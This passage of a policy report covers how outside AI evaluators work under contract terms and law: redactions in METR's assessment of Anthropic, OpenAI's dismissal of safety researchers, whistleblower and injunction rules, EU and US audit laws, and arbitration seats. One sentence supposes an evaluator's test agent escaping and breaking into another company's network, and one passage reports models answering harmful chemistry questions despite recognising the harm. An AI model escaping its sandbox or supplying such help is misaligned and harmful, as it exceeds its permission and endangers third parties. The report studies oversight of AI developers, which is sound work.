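OpenAI also restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Apollo can use that information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

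Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in August. If Apollo has access to the monitoring records, it can look for the gap and publish what it finds. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI refuses, readers may learn that Apollo has unconfirmed information about monitoring, but not that the system was off.

The attestation rule has a reasonable basis, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an evaluator that printed every remark would soon publish something false. But asking for an attestation tells OpenAI what an employee said, and often makes it easy to guess who said it. According to Boise State Public Radio, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without pre-approval. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people.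 Employees with something embarrassing to report still have good reason to stay silent, and readers cannot learn from either rule how often that happens.

### METR's November assessment as a test

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far of how redaction works in practice. METR worked under older terms than those Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat that the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Under the older terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

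METR's work with Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about fifteen interviews on agreed topics, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and internal documents on research done by AI. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant data that it considered too sensitive even for METR. It gave METR free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

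METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, but the main measurement remained. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report also disclosed codenames for recent unreleased models and the months in which their training ended. Readers can examine METR's assumptions, but they can't rerun the benchmarks on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

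Readers could check much less of METR's forecast. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers had particular reason to want that evidence because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. METR also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted content.

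McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. METR replied, in effect, that the public now had to rely on its judgment "more than we consider ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them, and he wanted Congress to subpoena the full version.

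Anthropic's argument is plausible for technical methods that a rival could copy. But outsiders could not tell which redactions protected such methods and which protected Anthropic's reputation or its coming share sale, because Anthropic both made the redactions and wrote the reasons for them. A Swiss evaluator that signed the same contract would have had the same problem, because the redaction right came from the contract, not from Californian law.

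Even these weak terms allowed METR to contradict Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August claimed that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR published its conclusion that the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic had also left evidence out of its February report. METR received some of it through other collaborations, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* explained that METR had not reviewed whether the omission was appropriate.

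### The dismissals at OpenAI

A contract between a developer and an evaluator does little to protect the developer's own employees, who may lose their jobs for speaking too freely. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

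Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said investigators identified the researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, whom METR had hired as a contractor for the investigation. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI said it hadn't approved Signal for such contacts, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that none of this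 was about raising safety concerns.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, which she called a mistake and said she had reported at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt, whom METR later hired, denies leaking anything confidential.

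OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle who is right. The dismissals affect other employees either way. The three fired researchers warned in an open letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. An employee who doesn't know which channels, topics or people are allowed will probably avoid evaluators altogether. OpenAI's later rules on pre-approved staff clarify the limits but set them narrowly.

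### What the governing law can change

Courts in California, England, Germany and Switzerland usually respect the parties' choice of governing law and of courts or arbitrators, but they apply some of their own rules whatever the contract provides. The parties' choice doesn't determine which law protects the evaluator's employees, whether a third party can sue for defamation, or whether a test is a computer crime.

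All four legal systems protect a report to the authorities better than a report to the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 forbids developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, which probably excludes an outside evaluator's staff. The law also might not have protected an OpenAI employee who spoke to METR, because telling an evaluator about a danger is not the same as telling the attorney general. A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule is broader in one respect, because it forbids anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission. That could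 cover an evaluator who finds that a developer has misled investors about a danger.

A 1998 English law voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent certain disclosures in the public interest. The law doesn't cover a secrecy agreement between an evaluator and a developer, but English judges have developed a separate defence. In the 1980s two former technicians at Lion Laboratories, which made a breath-testing device for the police, gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the device's accuracy. The company obtained an injunction, but the Court of Appeal lifted it because the risk of wrongful drink-driving convictions outweighed the company's right to confidence. An evaluator with internal records showing that a model's safeguards fail could make the same argument, but it would have to do so in court, at its own expense and without knowing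 the outcome.

Germany's whistleblower law of 2023, which implements an EU directive, fits evaluators best. It protects people who learn through their work of wrongdoing at another organisation as well as at their own employer, and it voids agreements that restrict its protections. But it covers only breaches of listed laws, and a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken one. It also normally requires people to report to an authority before going public, unless the danger is imminent or the authority fails to act in time.

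Switzerland best protects an evaluator's files from foreign prosecutors, but it gives the evaluator's staff the weakest protection if they want to speak out. It has no comparable law protecting whistleblowers in private companies, and its parliament rejected one in 2020. Under the case law, an employee should normally go first to the employer, then to the authorities, and to the public only as a last resort. An employee dismissed for reporting correctly can win up to six months' pay but usually cannot get the job back. Revealing a trade secret in breach of a contractual duty can also be a crime.

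### How quickly a court can block a report

A developer that wants to stop a report has to act before publication. In all four places a judge can make a temporary order within days, and in urgent cases within hours, sometimes without hearing the evaluator. The four places differ more in the legal test for an order than in how quickly a judge can make one.

American courts are very reluctant to ban speech in advance because of the First Amendment. In California, a temporary order made without notice usually lasts about two weeks before a hearing. But an evaluator that has signed a redaction clause has given up much of its First Amendment protection. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for the review his contract required. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no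 classified information, but Snepp still lost his profits. A court would look first at the contract, though it might be less strict with a nonprofit than with a former spy.

In England, the Human Rights Act allows a judge to ban publication before trial only if satisfied that the developer is likely to win, which usually means more likely than not. Since 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has insisted that judges in media cases normally let the other side respond before they rule, even when they decide quickly. Swiss law has a stricter test for temporary orders against periodical media, but a court might not treat an evaluator that publishes occasional reports as periodical media.

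Courts can make a developer pay for losses if an order delaying publication turns out to be unjustified. This is a weak deterrent, because a nonprofit that gives its reports away loses almost no money when one appears three months late. The loss falls on readers, who can't claim for it. If the report concerns a model due for release within the month, even a short order might be as useful to the developer as winning the case.

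### Defamation and anti-hacking rules

A developer can also sue an evaluator over a published report, and so can a rival or contractor that the report mentions. In California, a well-known company would normally have to prove that the statement was false and that the evaluator knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. The state also lets defendants seek early dismissal of weak suits over public speech and recover their legal fees. In England, the defendant has to prove that the statement was true, although a company suing must show serious financial loss and the defendant can argue that publication was in the public interest. American courts won't enforce a foreign libel judgment that doesn't meet American standards for protecting speech, so an English ruling would worry an evaluator based in London much more than one based in Berkeley.

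In 1975 Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave product testers wide latitude as long as they work neutrally, competently and with an honest effort to be accurate. The case was a complaint by a maker of ski bindings against Stiftung Warentest, a consumer-testing foundation. Under that precedent, an AI evaluator that could show how it ran its tests would have a strong defence, which is another reason not to delete transcripts too early.

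The Swiss record is less encouraging. In the early 1990s Hans Ulrich Hertel, a retired scientist, claimed that food from microwave ovens was dangerous. An association of appliance makers sued him under the law on unfair competition, although he was not a competitor, and Swiss courts banned him from repeating the claim. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights held that the ban violated his freedom of expression. Hertel took about five years to win, though his science was weak and a careful evaluator would be in a better position.

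Testing can be illegal if the evaluator exceeds its permission. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the British Computer Misuse Act, and provisions of the German and Swiss criminal codes all prohibit unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but this doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and a study of whether a model deceives its users may not count as security research. The British act, as passed, has no defence for researchers acting in the public interest. EU member states also differ, as Belgium changed its law in 2023 to protect, under certain conditions, people who find and report security flaws.

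An evaluator with a signed agreement is less likely to be sued or suspended, because the developer can authorise the work in writing. Independent researchers who test public products in breach of the terms of service are the most exposed. More than a hundred AI researchers signed an open letter in 2024 asking companies to promise not to sue or suspend such people for good-faith testing. This kind of promise, called a legal safe harbour, works in any country but binds only the company that makes it.

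### Clauses worth writing in any country

Most of what went wrong in 2026 was a matter of contract terms, and the parties can write better ones without moving anywhere. An evaluator should ask for at least the following:

- The contract lists the only grounds for redaction, such as security, trade secrets and personal data. It excludes embarrassment explicitly, as Apollo's terms do for unfavourable findings.
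- The developer gives a reason for each redaction within a fixed time, perhaps ten business days. If it misses the deadline, the evaluator can publish.
- The evaluator may say what kind of evidence is missing, how much its conclusions depend on it, and whether it disagrees with the redaction.
- An outside reader whom both sides accept sees the full report and decides disputed redactions. Transluce's arrangement with the Safety and Security Committee is a start, but a retired judge or a technical expert outside the company would be more convincing.
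- Nothing in the contract prevents the evaluator or its staff from reporting a serious danger to named authorities in the developer's home state, the host state and any country in immediate danger.
- The developer promises not to punish employees for talking to the evaluator in good faith, and names the approved channels. It answers each request for an attestation by a deadline and doesn't try to identify the employee.
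- The developer authorises the tests in writing, lists the systems they cover, and agrees not to sue over honest mistakes within that list.
- If the developer ends the work early, the evaluator can publish what it has found so far, under the same redaction rules.
- Before asking a court to block a report, the developer gives the evaluator two days' notice, except where publication would put weights or working attack code in circulation.

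A developer will resist some of these terms. The evaluator should insist on the clause on reporting dangers, because the statutes protect outside evaluators unevenly. The clause should define the danger carefully, because an evaluator that could take any worry to any government would become an unofficial inspector, and few developers would let it in.

The clauses on employees would have helped in October only if the dispute was about contact with METR. If OpenAI's account is right, no clause would or should have protected the three employees. Employees would also need to be able to enforce these clauses themselves, since an evaluator that depends on the developer for access is unlikely to sue on their behalf. English and German law allow a contract to give outsiders that right expressly, and California law can also let intended beneficiaries enforce a promise.

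A contract can't solve problems that come from people or governments outside it. A developer can't promise that its government will allow an export or that a prosecutor won't demand the files, and neither side can waive Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code. The developer also can't authorise tests on another company's servers. If an evaluator's test agent escaped and broke into a third party's network, that party could still sue the evaluator, and prosecutors might open a criminal investigation, even if the developer had granted a generous safe harbour.

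## Matching the location to the laws that require or use evaluations

A contract gives an evaluator only the access the developer agrees to, and a neutral host state can rarely compel more. If Switzerland or Singapore ordered foreign developers to open their models to local evaluators, a developer with no staff or property there could ignore the order, or leave the country and lose little revenue. In practice, only the developer's home state, or a jurisdiction whose market is too valuable to leave, can compel access. An evaluator in a neutral country therefore depends on a voluntary promise, such as the White House Accord, or on another jurisdiction's law. It should find out whether it would qualify under such laws before it registers anywhere.

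### The European Commission's power to open a model

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the Act has allowed the Commission, through its AI Office, to evaluate these models (European Commission, *Article 92*). The AI Office may do this to check a developer's compliance when documents have not settled the question, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations and can demand access to a model through an API or by other means, including source code.

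The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows the Commission to ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while testers are using it. The Commission may also ask for any access the developer's own employees have, and it can make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity. No known contract gives an outside evaluator this much access, and even METR cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models.

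Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the European market if it has initial evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage.

These powers depend on the developer wanting to sell in Europe. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, it probably kept the model outside the Act. A US export order could also forbid what the Commission demanded. The developer would then have to break one of the two laws, and would probably accept the European fine because American export law carries criminal penalties.

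Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires experts to be based in the EU. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or use ordinary procurement, but each route could favour Europeans. A call can add its own criteria, the Act requires fair geographical representation on the panel, and EU procurement is normally open only to firms from the EU and from countries that have a procurement agreement with it. A Swiss or British evaluator would therefore have better prospects than a Kenyan one. METR's contract with the AI Office suggests that evaluators based in California are not excluded, although nothing indicates that the contract involves compelled access.

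The Act is stricter about the organisations that certify high-risk AI products, such as some medical devices. These organisations must be established in a member state, unless the EU has an agreement with their home country. An evaluator in Geneva that also wanted to certify these products might need an EU subsidiary.

The rules on independence could exclude more experts than any rule on location. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether it has had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such links don't disqualify an expert automatically, but METR, Apollo and Transluce would all have agreements to declare. An evaluator that had never worked for a developer would have fewer links to declare but less experience. Experts must also keep what they learn confidential, and the regulation gives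 them no right to publish.

### Evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires external evaluations, but signatories can skip them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

To qualify under the Code, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models, adequate information security and an agreement to protect the developer's confidential material. The Code does not restrict where the evaluator is based. But the developer chooses the evaluator and can pay for the work, so a company could satisfy the Code with a friendly evaluator in a neutral country.

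Signatories also promise to give some outside evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings. The evaluators must follow rules, such as not deliberately reading users' private data or disrupting the service. This resembles the legal safe harbour that AI researchers asked for in 2024, and it could help an independent evaluator in any country.

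### What the American states require

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. SB 315, enacted in the summer of 2026, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with the act, assesses its internal controls and recommends improvements (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Most of this work requires access to the company's documents and staff, so a foreign auditor would have to do much of it in the United States.

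The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Wilson Sonsini says the auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the public is entitled to a high-level summary within 30 days.

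None of these law firms mentions a requirement for auditors to be American or to register in Illinois. A competent association in Geneva could apparently audit OpenAI if export rules allowed its staff to see the material. The meaning of "financial interest" may matter more. Accenture, which earns money by selling Anthropic's products, could audit Anthropic if the term covers only ownership, but not if it includes commercial partnerships. The EU's independence test is clearer on this point because it refers to contracts.

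In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasted Illinois with California and New York, neither of which then required independent audits. In September California enacted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which concerns AI auditors. Early drafts of SB 813 let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and gave certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. The version of AB 1405 that the state Assembly passed in 2025 made auditors enrol with a state agency before doing any audit required by California law. A foreign evaluator could meet an enrolment rule by filing forms and paying a fee, unless the final text also requires a Californian office or agent. Evaluators should check the signed versions of both laws for such a requirement, and for conflict-of-interest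 rules and starting dates.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's 2025 transparency law, it requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to hire any. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment". A developer can choose an evaluator in any country, or say that it uses none.

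### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, would add federal audits. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual outside audit of developers that had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own published safety framework. The bill's rules on auditors' competence and financial interests are almost the same as those in Illinois.

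A company could pass that audit by faithfully following a weak framework. The bill therefore also requires the largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the three years, to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models the company used only internally, and would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

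A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license IVOs. Applicants would have to explain their testing methods, disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry. The department could revoke a licence if models that the IVO verified turned out to be unsafe. Fathom, which has promoted this approach, argues that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" will adapt faster than fixed rules. But the developer would still choose its IVO, and a strict one might lose clients to a lenient one. The threat of losing a licence would discourage leniency only if the government noticed the IVO's mistakes, and it might not notice them until a disaster happened.

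The bill would solve some of the problems METR had at Anthropic. A developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and could impose only narrow security restrictions. The developer could still redact the public report, but only on listed grounds and with a reason for each redaction. Federal and state law officers could ask the under secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad, and the under secretary would have 30 days to decide. IVOs would also be immune from most lawsuits over harm caused by a model they had assessed, but not from a developer's defamation claim.

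The bill sets no residence or nationality requirement for auditors or IVOs, although the department's regulations could add one. Its definition of deployment excludes sharing a model with outside evaluators, so an emergency order that only suspended deployment would not stop their tests. But the bill does not exempt foreign evaluators from export controls. Federal officials could also demand an IVO's unredacted reports and supporting materials, which the IVO would have to keep for at least five years. By becoming licensed, an evaluator in Geneva would therefore agree to give the US government files that Swiss law might otherwise have helped it withhold, and it would need Swiss legal advice on whether it could lawfully send them.

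The bill is still far from becoming law. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on developers, which could have ended the Illinois audits before they started. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November, the revised bill would let more protective state laws survive, but that its full text was not yet public. The bill expires with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House controlled by Democrats.

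The table compares the main laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Who may evaluate | Conflict-of-interest rules | Location or registration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Experts whom the Commission appoints | The Commission weighs shared owners, staff and resources, and contracts with any developer over at least 12 months | No need to be based in the EU; experts enter through a call, the scientific panel or procurement | In force since August 2026 |
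| EU Code of Practice | Qualified outside evaluators whom the developer chooses | Evaluators must be independent of the developer | No location rule | Voluntary, in use |
| Illinois SB 315 | A competent auditor whom the developer hires | No financial interest on either side; pay can't depend on results | No rule reported | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verification organisations and auditors under state rules | To check in the signed texts | An earlier version of AB 1405 required enrolment | Enacted in September 2026 |
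| New York RAISE Act | Anyone whom the developer chooses to use | The developer describes its own practice | No rule reported | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | A competent auditor whom the developer hires | As in Illinois | No residence rule | Bill under revision |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | An organisation with a Commerce Department licence | Independence from the AI industry; disclosure of funding | Federal licence; no residence rule so far | Bill under revision |

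### What official status can cost

Working for a government can give an evaluator legal force and better access, but the government may then decide what the public learns. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI, the federal testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. CAISI expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings with other agencies.

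The executive order also set up a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the rules in August and decided not to publish them. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, only participating companies would get the details, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a "trusted partner" with early access. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus described them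 as only "very partly" revealing.

Some of this secrecy has a serious security justification. Officials feared that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model can do might show attackers which one to use and how. Publishing the test questions would also spoil them for later use. The executive order therefore makes the benchmarks for advanced hacking skills classified.

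The argument for secrecy is much stronger for questions and working attacks than for conclusions. Scale AI has since published results from DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test it developed in partnership with the same federal centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 models averaged roughly 50 per cent accuracy, and the best scored around 67 per cent. Models often answered even when they recognised that the information could be used for harm. Scale's head of policy said the test data remained hidden from the models. The public can therefore learn how models handle dangerous chemistry without seeing the material that would spoil the test.

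By November the centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had still not resumed publishing, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties might bring the centre more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

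Moving to a neutral country would not remove this risk, because a Swiss or Singaporean minister could also tell a state institute to stop publishing. Before accepting official work, an evaluator should get a written right to publish at least its conclusions, the limits on its access and the fact that a government has withheld something. Separating official and independent projects would also help, but only if different people worked on them, because someone who has read a secret report on a model can't easily write a public one about it without using what they know.

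### What mutual recognition would require

Even a published evaluation may have no official value in another country. Under mutual recognition, governments agree in advance to accept certain tests or certificates from one another. One of the best precedents is the Common Criteria arrangement for the security of computer products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States signed the first version in 1998, and around 30 countries now take part.

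Suppose a Japanese company makes a firewall and wants to sell it to government offices in Germany and Canada. It writes a document listing the threats the firewall should resist and the protections it provides, then hires a commercial laboratory that Japan's certification body has approved. The laboratory examines the design, tests the product and writes a report. The certification body reviews the report and issues a certificate for that version of the firewall. Germany and Canada accept the certificate without repeating the work, partly because participating countries periodically inspect one another's certification bodies.

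Some members of the arrangement issue certificates, while others, including Britain since 2019, only accept them. Singapore issues certificates but Switzerland is not a member, so political neutrality doesn't determine whose certificates other countries accept. China uses a national version of the same technical standard but is outside the arrangement, so its ministries have no duty to accept foreign certificates.

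The arrangement also works least well for the deepest evaluations. It uses seven levels of assurance, and members originally recognised certificates up to the fourth. Since 2014 they have generally recognised them only up to the second, unless the product meets a more detailed set of requirements that members wrote together. Members can also refuse a certificate on national security grounds. Governments would probably treat AI evaluations the same way, accepting a foreign report on a few weeks of API testing long before they accepted a foreign audit of a company's secrets.

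An equivalent for AI would need agreed tests, and government institutes have so far run only a few joint tests. It would also need a public body in each country to approve evaluators and inspect their work, and a way to check those bodies. Each certificate would have to name the exact model version and safeguards, and would lapse when the developer changed either, which could happen frequently. Anthropic built and installed a new filter for Fable within three weeks last June, while Common Criteria security evaluations often take months.

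Access is a harder problem for AI models than for firewalls, because a firewall maker can send its product to the laboratory. A Singaporean evaluator might need American permission to test an American model, so a recognition agreement would do little for neutral countries unless the models' home states also promised to license approved foreign evaluators. The United States might prefer an agreement under which only American evaluators tested American models and everyone else accepted the results. If China or the EU got the same right for its own models, that would still be mutual recognition, but it would leave no work for an evaluator in a third country.

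Governments could start by recognising only an evaluator's measurements. The evaluator would certify that it ran certain tests on a certain model and got certain results, and each government would decide whether the model was safe enough. Countries are unlikely to agree soon on what is safe enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, the test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and another country might want a stricter limit or expect fewer of the benefits.

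Recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests. Switzerland and the EU have long had an agreement to accept each other's product certificates. In May 2021 the Swiss government broke off talks on a wider treaty with the EU, and the EU did not update the part of the agreement that covered medical devices. Swiss device manufacturers then had to meet the requirements for companies from outside the EU. An AI evaluator in Zurich whose reports the EU accepted only because of such an agreement could lose that recognition in the same way.

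## How parties choose a neutral seat for arbitration

Companies that trade across borders can settle contract disputes through international commercial arbitration, in which both sides agree that private arbitrators, not judges, will decide. A treaty makes most countries accept these decisions from abroad, but an AI evaluator in Zurich or Singapore would have no such treaty. Businesses and their lawyers have spent decades choosing neutral places for arbitration, and their experience shows how much the choice can achieve.

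### What the seat decides

Suppose a Brazilian mining company orders ships from a Korean shipyard. Neither wants to sue in the other's courts, so the contract sends any dispute to three arbitrators, with London as the seat. When the ships arrive late, the mining company files a claim. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a chair, usually from a third country. The arbitrators read the documents, hear witnesses and issue a decision, called an award, that binds both companies.

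The seat is the place whose law and courts govern the arbitration, wherever the hearings take place. The arbitrators could meet in Singapore because the witnesses live nearby, or hold every session by video, and their award would still be an English one. The seat determines several things:

- The courts of the seat supervise the process. They can appoint an arbitrator if one side refuses to, and remove one who is biased.
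- Those courts can also annul the award, on grounds set by their own country's law. In England, a party can sometimes appeal on a point of English law, although many contracts exclude this. Swiss courts don't hear such appeals. They annul an international award for its outcome only if that outcome is incompatible with public policy, meaning the most basic values of the legal system.
- The courts of the seat can make emergency orders, for example to freeze assets or preserve evidence before the arbitrators take office. Courts elsewhere can sometimes help, but their powers vary.
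- The law of the seat may govern the arbitration clause itself. English law has made this the rule since August 2025 unless the parties expressly choose otherwise, as NYU Law's *Stress-Testing Arbitration* explains.

### How an award takes effect abroad

If the shipyard loses and doesn't pay, the mining company has to ask a court to enforce the award in a country where the shipyard has money. The United Nations' *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958), usually called the New York Convention, obliges courts in its more than 170 member states to treat foreign awards as binding and enforce them. If one party sues despite a valid agreement to arbitrate, these courts must also refer the dispute to arbitration when the other party asks.

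A court may refuse to enforce an award only on the grounds that the Convention lists. The company resisting enforcement has to prove one of five defects:

- The arbitration agreement was invalid, or a party lacked the legal capacity to make it.
- The company did not get proper notice or could not present its case.
- The award decided matters that the parties had not submitted to arbitration.
- The choice of arbitrators or the procedure did not follow the parties' agreement.
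- The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has annulled or suspended it.

The court can also refuse on its own initiative if its law doesn't allow arbitration of that kind of dispute, or if enforcement would violate its public policy. It can't refuse just because it thinks the arbitrators misread the contract. Under the Convention a court "may" refuse, so it can enforce an award despite a defect. French courts have enforced awards that courts at the seat had annulled.

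### What parties say they look for

Queen Mary University of London's *2025 International Arbitration Survey*, produced with the law firm White & Case, is based on 2,402 questionnaires collected in late 2024 and 117 interviews. Respondents could name up to five preferred seats. London was the most popular, chosen by 34 per cent, followed by Singapore and Hong Kong with 31 per cent each, Beijing with 20, and Paris and Shenzhen with 19 each. New York had 13 per cent, Shanghai 11, Geneva 10 and Dubai 7.

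Interviewees gave much the same reasons for choosing a seat as in earlier surveys. They wanted local courts that support arbitration, a neutral and impartial legal system, a good arbitration law and a strong record of enforcing awards. They also valued consistency a great deal. One interviewee had never found Singapore unpredictable, while some complained that French courts had recently annulled awards in disputes involving alleged corruption. Sixty-one per cent of respondents thought other countries should not enforce an award that courts at the seat had annulled, so most were willing to accept the decisions of the courts they had chosen, even mistaken ones.

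These are mainly the views of people who work in arbitration, not of the companies that pay for it. About two-thirds of the respondents were private lawyers, arbitrators or both, and only a tenth worked in-house for a company or government. Nearly half practised in the Asia-Pacific region, which helps explain why Beijing and Shenzhen ranked high. The percentages don't measure how many arbitrations each city hosts.

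Even so, the ranking suggests that political neutrality matters less than one might expect. Britain and France are both members of NATO, yet London and Paris finished well ahead of Geneva, and Zurich had only 5 per cent. The mining company and the shipyard need a neutral forum with judges they both trust, and they have no particular reason to care about Britain's alliances.

### Sanctions and Russian courts

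Britain's alliances matter much more when one party is Russian. In the Queen Mary survey, 30 per cent of those who answered a question about sanctions had chosen a different seat because of them, 27 per cent had faced administrative obstacles, such as banks that would not handle payments, and 25 per cent had struggled to find lawyers or arbitrators. Interviewees said Dubai, Hong Kong and Singapore were becoming more popular for these disputes. The number of Russian parties in cases at Singapore's main arbitration centre rose from 3 in 2020 to 26 in 2024, according to Akin's *Sanctions* (2026). But sanctions forced one Singapore arbitration to end.

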